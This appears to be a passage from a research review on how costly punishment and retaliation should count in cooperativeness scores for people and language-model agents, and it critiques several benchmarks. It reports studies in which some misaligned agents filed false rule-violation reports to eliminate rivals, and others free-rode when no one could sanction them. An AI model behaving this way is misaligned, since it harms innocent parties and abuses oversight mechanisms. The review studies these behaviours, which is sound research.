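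In most of the games, the participant started with 70 pence and another player with less. The other player could steal 20 pence from the participant or do nothing, and the participant could then pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of the other player's money. The games varied who was ahead after the theft, whether a computer made the other player's choice, whether the victim was the participant or somebody else, and whether the fine destroyed 30 pence or only 10. Each motive for punishing predicts a different pattern of choices. For example, somebody who wants to deter thieves has no reason to fine a player for a theft that a computer chose, but somebody who wants to get even might.

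| Motive | Decisions out of 12 in which it leads to a fine | People whose choices fit exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | 0 | 43.4% |
| Avoid ending up behind the other player | 1 | 6.4% |
| Make everyone's payoffs more equal | 2 | 6.8% |
| Get ahead of the other player | 2 | 0.1% |
| Deter someone who stole from the participant | 4 | 0.7% |
| Enforce a norm against stealing | 5 | 1.2% |
| Take revenge for a loss | 5 | 0.5% |
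| Punish only people who did not steal | 6 | 0% |
| Improve one's position relative to the other player | 10 | 0.2% |
| No exact match | – | 40.6% |

People with opposite aims can therefore have the same punishment rate. Someone who wants equal payoffs and someone who wants to come out ahead both impose fines in two of 12 decisions, and someone enforcing a norm fines as often as someone taking revenge. A score that counts fines is the same for both people in each pair.

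People who cared more about others' payoffs in a separate test were more likely to punish for the sake of equality, but also more likely to never punish. These two tendencies affect the overall correlation in opposite directions, which may partly explain why it is so small elsewhere.

The exact percentages depend on the design. A single slip put someone in the "no exact match" row, although a statistical model that allowed for slips also ranked never punishing first and equality second. The evidence for the equality motive weakened when the researchers added a pattern they had not expected, fining only in the game where somebody else was the victim. The games were also one-shot, so punishers could not benefit from deterrence, and people who would punish to deter in a longer relationship may have punished less. Most of those who never punished said they would have done so if it had been free.

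Recording whether punishers themselves cooperate would help to separate some of these people. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) does this in a prisoner's dilemma with fines. It distinguishes "moral" punishment, in which a cooperator fines a defector, from "hypocritical" punishment, in which one defector fines another, and from antisocial punishment. It also accounts for a general tendency to fine regardless of what happened. Moral punishment was more common when most partners cooperated than when most defected, so even this narrower measure depends on how a player's partners behave.

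Some people are slightly more inclined than others to fine people, regardless of how much those people contribute. In Eriksson and colleagues' analysis of the 16 cities, students who fined low contributors more often also tended to fine high contributors more often. The correlation within groups averaged 0.29 and was positive in every city, from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh.

Their experiment in Sweden included a version in which another group member chose each player's contribution to the pot. A high contribution then helped the group but cost the player whose tokens were used. Among people who had earlier fined only low contributors, 60 percent at least once fined the person choosing for them for giving too much, and 37 percent did so for giving too little. Many people who had seemed to be enforcing cooperation were apparently willing to fine anyone who cost them money.

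People who often punish free-riders are no less generous, but they are somewhat more likely to fine cooperators too, with a correlation of 0.29. That tendency is the best support in these experiments for scoring punishment negatively. But the correlation is far too weak to justify treating an individual enforcer as an aggressor, and a score that records whom an agent fines can count antisocial punishment directly.

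### What a correlation near zero does to a total score

Suppose that $C$ measures how much an agent contributes and $P$ how readily it fines defectors, and that the two are uncorrelated and vary equally. A designer adds them up as $S = C + wP$, where $w$ is the weight of punishment. Because $P$ is unrelated to $C$, it adds nothing to the covariance between the total and contributions, but it makes the total's variance $1 + w^2$ times as large. The correlation between the total and contributions is therefore

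$$\operatorname{corr}(S, C) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}$$

The weight is squared, so positive and negative weights dilute the score equally. If two designers use the same weight with opposite signs, their totals correlate at $(1 - w^2)/(1 + w^2)$.

| Size of the weight | Correlation of either total with contributions | Correlation between the plus total and the minus total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
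| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

At a weight of 1, punishment accounts for half of the variation in the total. If both measures follow a bell curve, the total then ranks one in four pairs of agents in the opposite order from their contributions. At a weight of 0.5, it does so for one in seven pairs. The two designers' totals are uncorrelated at a weight of 1, even though both call theirs a cooperativeness score.

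If contributing and punishing are only weakly correlated, the sign given to punishment hardly affects how closely the score tracks contributing. With a correlation of 0.05, equal variation and a weight of 1 on punishment, the score correlates with contributing at 0.72 if punishment is added and 0.69 if it is subtracted. Unequal variation matters more. If fines vary twice as much between agents as contributions do, a weight of 0.5 on fines has the effect of a weight of 1, so a designer who adds up raw numbers may give punishment far more influence than intended. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, but the correlation has to be measured separately in them.

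Adding $P$ to the score is coherent if punishing defectors counts as a form of cooperation, because $P$ is then part of what the score should measure and doesn't dilute it. But in that case the plus sign follows from the definition, and the evidence on character no longer supports it. The total would also combine two traits that vary independently, so an agent that contributes a lot and never punishes could get the same score as one that contributes an average amount and punishes a lot.

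### Character and effect

Whether punishers are themselves cooperative is easily confused with whether punishment makes others cooperate. According to the review *Punishment*, the biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker defined punishment to include only acts after which the target behaved more cooperatively towards the punisher. The review treats the punisher's cooperativeness and the target's response as separate predictions, and finds problems with both.

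In the 16-city data, groups that punished free-riders more also contributed more, but the individuals who punished them were no more generous than the rest.

There is no contradiction, because a fine changes a free-rider's incentives in the same way no matter who pays for it. D loses 15 tokens whether B is a committed cooperator or a free-rider who contributed out of caution. Weber and colleagues conclude that groups need enough people willing to punish, and that it matters little whether those people are also willing to cooperate. Motives could still matter if the target can guess them. Claessens and colleagues suggest that a fine may provoke retaliation instead of cooperation if it looks like an attempt to get ahead.

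Evidence that fines work is a reason to credit an agent for the effect its fines have in a particular setting, such as higher contributions from others, but a poor reason to expect the agent to contribute when nobody can fine it.

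## How language-model agents punish

In people, punishing and cooperating are almost unrelated, but this may not hold for language models. Researchers have had these models play similar games, with the same option to pay to fine other players, and most report how often or how heavily the agents punished. To decide whether that punishment counts as cooperativeness or conflict-proneness, we would also need to know whom the agents punished, what it cost, and whether the group ended up better off.

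### Do the fines hit free-riders?

Suppose B again has five points to assign, after seeing that A gave 20 tokens, C gave 12 and D gave nothing. B could put all five on any one of them, and B's fines would total five points in each case.

A *targeting slope* separates the three cases. It is the slope $s$ of the straight line that best fits the punishment points each player received, $r$, to the tokens that player contributed, $g$:

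$$r = a + s\,g$$

A negative slope means that low contributors receive the heavier fines, and a positive slope means that high contributors do.

| B's five points go to | Targeting slope |
|---|---|
| D, who gave 0 | −0.26 |
| C, who gave 12 | +0.03 |
| A, who gave 20 | +0.23 |

The slope $s$ also determines whether the fines make contributing worthwhile. In the standard game, putting one more token in the pot costs the giver 0.6 tokens and changes their fines by $s$ points, or $3s$ tokens. The giver therefore ends up with more tokens only if the slope is below −0.2.

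Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, measured this slope for six versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Groups of four copies played ten rounds of the standard game, in which each player could anonymously fine each of the others up to ten points.

| Parameters (billions) | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines |
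|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

If Teo's unit of punishment is one point, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent that gave ten tokens instead of none paid six tokens for its generosity and lost about 19 more in fines. The option to punish lowered final contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. Teo's benchmark for people is a rise of about 12 tokens. (That is a demanding benchmark, since fines did nothing for contributions in some of the 16 cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied.)

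The 32-billion-parameter model fined mainly low contributors. At a slope of −0.25, an agent that withheld a token saved 0.6 tokens and lost 0.75 to fines. Fehr and Gächter's strangers in Zurich faced almost the same incentive, and fines tripled their contributions, but the model's contributions fell slightly. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 agents mostly keep giving the same amount, or drift upwards, whatever happens during the game. If so, even well-aimed fines would have little effect on how much they give.

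Revenge doesn't explain the positive slopes. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. People who fine cooperators often seem to be retaliating, but the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models already fined high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been fined. Teo suggests these models pick out the most conspicuous contributor.

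These results come from a single-author working draft about small models, and the slopes are unstable. The seven-billion-parameter model's slope was −0.54 in the first round and +0.54 over the whole game. It also changed substantially depending on whether Teo called the fine a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or "punishment". The 14-billion-parameter model's final contributions ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens depending on the fine's name, a wider gap than the one between playing with and without fines. Teo's software also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, which hides some punishment and probably pulls the slopes towards zero without changing their direction. The draft is decent evidence that language models can aim fines at contributors, but poor evidence of how often current models do so.

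### What the fines do to the group

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the standard game with a wider range of open-weight models, including versions of Qwen 1.5, 2.5 and 3, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Mistral. Nine of the models allowed a comparison of games with and without fines. In four of the nine, the option to fine significantly reduced final contributions, in the worst case by more than half of an agent's budget.

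The median model paid to punish in 97 percent of its games and spent 2.5 points per agent per round. At that rate, a group of four destroys 40 tokens a round, nearly as much as the 48 it would gain by moving from no contributions to full contributions.

Contributions fell further in models that spent more on fines, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. The fines may not have caused the fall, because agents may also fine more when contributions drop. But there was often little decline for fines to prevent. In games without fines, seven of the 11 models, unlike people, gave more at the end than at the start, and only one gave less. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave 99 and 97 percent of their tokens in the last round, so fines could hardly have raised their contributions.

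Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never fined anybody, but this doesn't show that they are forgiving, because they probably had no free-riders to fine. In games without fines, Qwen3-8B agents gave everything and Qwen3-14B agents gave exactly half on average.

In Alsobay and colleagues' games with people, chat improved the effect of fines more than any other setting did, but letting language models talk can make the losses worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, four models from 2024 (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) shared a group. When they could send messages, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent, but the average payoff over the game fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Agents that never contributed and never fined would have had 200. The paper attributes the drop to agents that announced cooperative intentions becoming targets for exploitation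 and punishment. When each token in the pot yielded four tokens for the group instead of 1.6, communication raised contributions to 100 percent and payoffs rose slightly.

Fines have also worked as strong-reciprocity theorists would expect, though only in a single five-round run described in *Bias Cascade* (2026). Without fines, contributions fell from 46 percent to zero. With fines, they started at 49 percent, rose to 56 percent and stayed there, and nobody needed to punish again after the initial punishment.

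*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a newer model. The researchers trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model, to work in teams whose members all received the same reward, and tested it at several points during training. With a punishment stage, agents contributed 94 to 97 percent of their tokens throughout. Without one, contributions reached 81 percent at training step 100, fell to 31 percent at step 150 and recovered to only about half. Groups that contribute 95 percent contain few free-riders, so the threat of a fine probably raised contributions more than actual fines did. We can't tell from contributions alone how much the agents spent on fines, or whether they fined any contributors.

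In another of their games, agents in two teams could spend tokens against the other team. The share of tokens they spent this way fell from 56 percent at step 50 of training to about 2 percent by steps 150 to 165. A score based only on this spending would suggest a large fall in conflict-proneness, even though the model's unenforced contributions to the public good collapsed at around the same point. The agents used the freed tokens for themselves and their own team, and never put more than 1 percent into the pool that benefited both teams.

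A model can also recognise defectors but fail to set fines large enough to deter them. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned each agent a strategy, such as defecting or punishing defectors. The agents reliably identified the players they were supposed to punish. But when the model also had to choose the size of the fine, defectors took over the population by the second iteration. When the fine was fixed at three units for each unit the punisher spent, the defectors changed strategy.

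### Models that prefer to reward

Agents that can reward as well as fine mostly choose to reward. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose between a group that allowed fines and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds and could switch groups each round. Members of the group with fines and rewards had 20 extra tokens to spend on them. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on a fine took away three.

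| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Fines per reward | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
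| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other models. Most of o1-mini's agents ended up free-riding in the group without sanctions, and one gave as its reason that nothing there enforced cooperation. The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort stuck to a fixed contribution of around half their tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the gap may not hold for newer reasoning models.

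There is a case for preferring rewards to fines, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether models with this preference understand deterrence at all. A reward moves a token from one player to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, while each fine point destroys four tokens. A group that can reward its contributors also has less need to fine anyone.

The ratio of fines to rewards is a poor measure of how much fines reduced payoffs. If nobody fined anyone, the average payoff in this game would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token the average agent contributed. For GPT-4o that comes to 48.2, almost exactly what its agents earned. For Llama 3.3 it comes to 51.2, but its agents earned 46.8. Fines apparently cost them about four tokens a round each, or two-fifths of what they had gained by cooperating. They gave out only six fines for every 100 rewards, so for fines to cost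 that much, they must have given out a great many rewards. By the same rough calculation, fines cost o3-mini at medium effort more than half of its gain. At high effort, its agents earned less than the 40 tokens that each would have had if nobody had contributed or fined.

Language models may not propose fining one another unless someone offers them the option. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares two ways of writing rules for groups of agents. In 30 runs where the agents discussed and proposed their own rules, they never suggested that one agent should pay to reduce another's payoff. Their rules contained many "penalties", but an overseer or the simulation itself was supposed to impose them. An evolutionary search, which varies a set of rules and keeps those that perform best, did arrive at costly punishment by peers.

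### Punishing on a stranger's behalf

When the choice is only whether to punish an unfair stranger, language models punish more than people do. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents built on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with more than 1,000 people. Each participant saw how one player had divided 30 points with another. They had 10 points of their own and could give up a set number of them, from zero to nine depending on the trial, to wipe out everything the first player had kept.

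People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models responded less gradually to inequality. They rarely punished an equal split, but punishment jumped at a split of 16 points to 14 and stayed high for more unequal splits. They were generally less sensitive to cost than people were, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two.

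At the highest price, punishing a 16–14 split destroys 25 points (nine of the punisher's and 16 of the target's), although the target took only one point more than an equal share. This fits the definition of punitiveness given earlier, but partly because the game doesn't allow a smaller fine. The game also has only one round, so the group can't earn any of the loss back.

Participants also punished more when they were asked to rate their emotions before deciding, and the increase was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people. A score based on such a game would therefore depend on whether the tester asked that question. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) also reports elevated punishment rates for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 in a third-party game, with a lot of variation within each model.

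*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested whether third-party punishment is a sign of trustworthiness in GPT-4o agents, as Jordan and colleagues had found in people. An agent watched a player refuse to share $10 and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Without further instructions, every agent punished. Some agents declined only when the researchers gave them personas, meaning descriptions of characters with different backgrounds.

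When given personas and a prompt to think about the other player's perspective, 64.8 percent of agents punished if their next partner would learn of it and 48.9 percent if nobody would. Cross and colleagues attribute this drop to reputation and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic motive. The agents' behaviour is at least consistent with that, but the researchers have not yet tested their prediction that it carries over to people.

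Agents that punished were also more trustworthy in the next game, returning 55 percent of the money available to them, while the others returned 45 percent. The gap is similar to the one in people. It seems to come from the personas, since it persisted when the researchers removed the prompt about the other player's perspective. A character described as fair-minded tends both to punish selfishness and to return money. The link is therefore better evidence about the characters GPT-4o can play than about GPT-4o itself. The agents also could not show trustworthiness by helping someone, an option that made punishment uninformative in Jordan and colleagues' experiment.

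### Enforcement as a weapon against rivals

In both third-party games, the only sensible target was somebody who had acted selfishly, but agents that compete with each other may have a reason to punish the innocent. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in agents built on Qwen3-Next-80B and repeated part of the study with GPT-OSS-120B. The agents could report each other for breaking rules, and a report removed the accused agent from the game. Agents gave up nothing to report, so this isn't costly punishment as defined here, but it raises the same question of who gets hurt.

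Half the agents in each simulation were ordinary. The researchers had trained the other half on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In a social media marketing contest and a contest between chatbot services, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, and rule-abiding agents disappeared nearly as fast as rule-breakers. Some of the badly trained agents explicitly reasoned about using reports to eliminate competitors.

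In a third simulation, where agents fished from the same lake, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interested, because overfishing by others reduced the catch for everyone. Accurate enforcement in one setting is therefore weak evidence that an agent is disposed to enforce rules, since it may be accurate only when that benefits it.

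Punishing false accusers helped, but removing every agent whose report failed a check sometimes excluded honest agents that had made a mistake. The most reliable system gave less weight to reports from agents that had filed false ones before, and increased the penalty with each further false report. It came first or second in 11 of 12 test conditions.

### Testing whom an agent would punish

A punishment rate doesn't show whether an agent enforces a norm or harms contributors. Games between copies of the same agent may not show this either, because if every copy contributes the same amount, there are no free-riders to fine and no way to measure how fines vary with contributions. In mixed groups, the slope of all fines received against contributions describes the group, so a score would need a separate slope for each punisher.

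Bin Tareaf ran into a version of this problem in the ultimatum game, where a responder can punish the proposer by rejecting an offer and giving up its own share. Most models never made offers in the range needed to show how responders decided, so Bin Tareaf showed each responder nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with 20 games for each offer. The same approach would work for fines. A tester could script the other players' contributions, from nothing to the full 20 tokens, and record how many points the agent assigns to each player.

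Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 rejected essentially every fixed offer, including equal splits. A rejection rate alone would not have shown that they turned down equal splits too, and a score that treated rejections as enforcement of fairness would rank these two models highest.

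## How existing evaluations of AI agents count punishment

Many scores of AI agents' cooperativeness come from games without fines, where an agent can punish only by withholding cooperation. A common summary of an agent's play is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which it cooperated. This rate doesn't count punishment separately, so refusing to cooperate with a defector lowers it as much as exploiting a cooperator does.

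### A small tournament

Suppose a tester has three agents play ten rounds against tit-for-tat and ten against an opponent that always defects. Under the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

| Agent | Cooperation rate | Points against tit-for-tat | Points against the defector | Points the defector earns |
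|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 55% | 30 | 9 | 14 |
| Always defects | 0% | 14 | 10 | 10 |

The constant cooperator has the highest cooperation rate and the worst result against the defector. The tit-for-tat agent cooperated with the cooperating partner in every round and with the defector in only one. Its cooperation rate is 45 percentage points lower than the constant cooperator's, entirely because it withheld cooperation from the defector in the other nine rounds.

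Scoring the agents by combined earnings would give the same order. The constant cooperator and the defector together earn 50 points, all of which go to the defector, while tit-for-tat and the defector together earn 23.

The tit-for-tat agent's cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. It would be 19 percent if nine in ten of them always defected and 100 percent if none did, though the agent's disposition would be the same.

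A grudger, which stops cooperating for good after one defection, would also score 55 percent in this tournament. To tell it apart from tit-for-tat, the tester needs an opponent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating. If that opponent defects only in round three, tit-for-tat defects once in reply and cooperates in nine of the ten rounds. The grudger cooperates in only three rounds and leaves the opponent with 11 points instead of 29. In this match a low cooperation rate does reflect something like conflict-proneness, since the grudger keeps harming a partner that stopped defecting after round three.

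### Cooperation rates of 25 language models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten of them measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group games. The average cooperation rate in these ten ran from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. (People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.)

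Affonso also reports how often each model cooperated just after its partner had cooperated or defected. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Cooperation rate | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
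| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | Moderate reciprocator |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | Grudge-holder |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate is only two points higher than Ministral 14B's, but Ministral cooperated with defectors almost five times as often as Haiku did and was less reliable with cooperators. If exploitability matters, Haiku is clearly the better partner, and the small gap in cooperation rates understates its advantage.

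Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate in the study, 71.5 percent over 72 matches of ten rounds, which is close to the most that any reciprocator could have scored. An agent that cooperated in every first round and then copied its partner's previous move would have scored about 75 percent if the partners had made the same moves. So most of the gap between 71.5 and 100 percent comes from withholding cooperation from partners who defected. About five in six of the model's defections after the first round were replies to a defection.

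That last figure doesn't measure good character, though. 70 percent of GPT-5 Nano's defections also followed a partner's defection, because its partners soon stopped cooperating with it. The two models differ in how they treat a partner that has just cooperated. Opus defected 7 percent of the time and Nano 98 percent.

The models also faced different partners. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one match for each combination of game and opponent. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72 percent of rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 50 percent. From the second round on, the two models' own cooperation rates were 32 percentage points apart. If both had faced the same mix of partners' moves and responded as they did in the study, the gap would have been between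 12 and 17 points. This adjustment overcorrects a little, because a model that defects more also provokes more defection. But some of the difference between models in the headline ranking is due to their opponents.

### Retaliation rates and grudges

A separate retaliation rate is informative only alongside the rate of cooperation after a partner has cooperated. Affonso's forgiveness rate, the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected, is 100 percent minus the retaliation rate, so it adds no information. GPT-5 Nano has a retaliation rate of 99 percent, higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 95.5 percent, because an agent that always defects also defects after every defection. Adding the retaliation rate to a cooperativeness score would reward Nano for defecting, and subtracting it would reward Llama 3.3, which cooperated more with defectors than with cooperators.

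Affonso sorts the models by both rates. Strict reciprocators cooperate more than 60 percent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 percent after defection. Grudge-holders are the strict reciprocators that cooperate less than 3 percent of the time after defection. GPT-4.1, at 1.5 percent, meets the grudge-holder definition, although Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. The three Gemini 3 models are grudge-holders, and Affonso describes their pattern as consistent with permanent retaliation.

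The evidence that the punishment is permanent is weak. Both rates depend only on the previous round, and a pure tit-for-tat player never cooperates right after a defection, so it would also count as a grudge-holder. Against an opponent that defects only in round three, tit-for-tat and the grudger both have a cooperation rate of zero after a defection. After the opponent cooperates, tit-for-tat always cooperates, while the grudger does so only a quarter of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 83.6 percent after cooperation is compatible with either strategy.

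The study gives good evidence that some models cooperate only while their partners can still respond. Every match had a known last round, after which nobody could retaliate by withholding cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round, 54 percent in the ninth and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56 percent of the time in the ninth round and 57 percent in the tenth. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds. A drop in the last round has little effect on a ten-round average. If Gemini 3 Pro had kept its ninth-round rate in the last round, its overall rate would have been only about five points higher. So an agent's cooperation rate falls when it punishes others by withholding cooperation, and rises when it cooperates out of fear that others will do the same.

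One of the 38 games in Affonso's evaluation lets a third party pay to punish an unfair division of money. The metrics for the fairness games cover the size of offers and the rate of rejection, but not how often a model paid to punish, so costly punishment has a weight of zero.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, and its results give no reason to expect them to behave like their predecessors. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four generations.

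### One benchmark, several signs

*M3-BENCH*, a set of 24 games with a library of indicators, scores behaviour, stated reasoning and messages separately. An appendix lists the behavioural indicators for every game, including several forms of punishment, and whether each raises or lowers the score.

| Game | What the agent does | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defects after the other player defected | Plus |
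| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates again after the other player has resumed cooperating | Plus |
| Public goods game | Gives less when others give less | Plus |
| Ultimatum game | Rejects an offer | Minus |
| Public goods game with voted rules | Pays to fine another player | Minus |
| Trust game on a network | Stops sending anything to a partner | Minus |
| Hidden traitor game | Helps vote out an actual traitor | Plus |
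| Hidden traitor game | Accuses an innocent player | Minus |

Retaliation and forgiveness can both count positively here because forgiveness has a different meaning than in Affonso's study. Here it means cooperating with a player who defected two rounds ago and has since cooperated. This definition detects a grudge much better than Affonso's, since tit-for-tat scores 100 percent on both indicators, while the grudger scores 100 percent on retaliation and zero on forgiveness.

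Retaliatory moves still lower the score through other indicators by more than they raise it through the retaliation indicator. For the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the behavioural score is the unweighted average of six indicators. Cooperation rate, retaliation, forgiveness and payoff raise it, while defecting in the last two rounds and switching between moves lower it. The table applies these indicators to the small tournament. It omits an indicator where a match gives no occasion for it and measures payoffs as a share of the 30 points that mutual cooperation would earn.

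| Agent | Against tit-for-tat | Against the defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 46 | 73 |
| Always defects | 49 | 47 | 48 |

Against the defector, the tit-for-tat agent gets full marks for retaliation, but its nine defections also cut its cooperation rate to 10 percent, and the last two count as endgame defection. The constant cooperator scores higher than tit-for-tat in that match despite getting zero for both retaliation and payoff. Even the agent that always defects scores slightly higher than tit-for-tat there. Measuring payoffs against the best possible reply to each opponent would shrink the constant cooperator's overall lead to about a point.

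The ranking of simple strategies looks sensible against the benchmark's own, much larger pool of opponents. Always defecting scores 47 in this game, tit-for-tat 84, a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat 86, and the best language model, GPT-5.1, 96. The baselines did not include a constant cooperator, so it's unclear whether tit-for-tat would have outscored one.

The same benchmark that rewards an agent for punishing defectors in one game penalises it for punishing unfair offers in the ultimatum game. The responder punishes an unfair offer by rejecting it, which is costly because both players then get nothing. If a proposer offers one unit out of ten and the responder accepts, the responder scores 100 out of 100 for acceptance and for efficiency, and 20 for equality. If the responder rejects the offer, it scores 100 for equality and zero for the other two. Rejecting therefore lowers the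 responder's average on these three indicators by about 40 points.

Punishment most clearly lowers an agent's score in a game where players can fine one another. Five players vote on a minimum contribution and on whether each token spent on a fine will take zero, one or two tokens from its target. They then contribute and can impose fines. Punishment frequency is one of five equally weighted indicators in the behaviour score, and it lowers the score regardless of whom the agent fines. An agent that fined somebody at every opportunity would score 20 points lower on behaviour than an otherwise identical agent that never fined anyone.

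Successful enforcement could raise the other four indicators, but most of the gain would go to agents other than the punisher. Two of the indicators, following the voted rule and contributing, measure each agent's own conduct, so a free-rider who starts contributing after a fine raises its own score. The punisher benefits only from the better group result, as does every bystander who left the fining to others. The scoring thus reproduces the second-order free-rider problem that theorists worry about among people.

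The hidden traitor game scores punishment most carefully. Two of the six players secretly sabotage the group's missions, and the players vote to remove suspects. The score goes up for removing a real traitor and down for a false accusation, so it depends on whether the target deserved to be punished. Fines aren't scored this way, even though the game records what everybody contributed.

These signs have little effect on an agent's total score, so one could infer almost nothing from the total about how the agent punishes. Behaviour makes up a third of a game's score when agents can talk, and each game is one of 24. Going from no retaliation to constant retaliation directly adds about a quarter of a point out of 100 to an agent's total, and constant fining directly subtracts slightly more.

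### Scoring reasons and threats

*M3-BENCH* also scores the reasons that agents give. Before each move, an agent writes a short explanation, and another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates it from 0 to 1 on eight qualities. These include punishment intent (a wish to punish, retaliate or sanction) and forgiveness intent (a willingness to restore cooperation after a defection). The list of signs covers only behaviour, so whether punishment intent should count for or against an agent remains open.

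The intent scale measures how explicitly an agent wrote about punishing, so it doesn't separate an agent that fines to deter from one that enjoys the harm, though rating intent could in principle do so. An agent that explained "I defect so that cooperation pays for both of us again" and one that wrote "I want this player to suffer" could both get a 1. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that the explanation may not be the real reason for the move. The prompt also instructs every agent to maximise its own total payoff and includes "retaliate" and "forgive" among its examples of a strategy, so some of the vocabulary comes from the test.

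The judge model gives each message one of 15 labels, among them a conditional offer ("if you do this, I will do that") and a threat or warning. In the benchmark's library of indicators, frequent threats count against an agent on the cooperative dimensions. Yet "I'll keep contributing if you do" and "I'll stop contributing if you don't" announce nearly the same policy. In the human experiments, the threat of a fine often sustained contributions with few fines, so an agent that states its threat openly might be helping the group.

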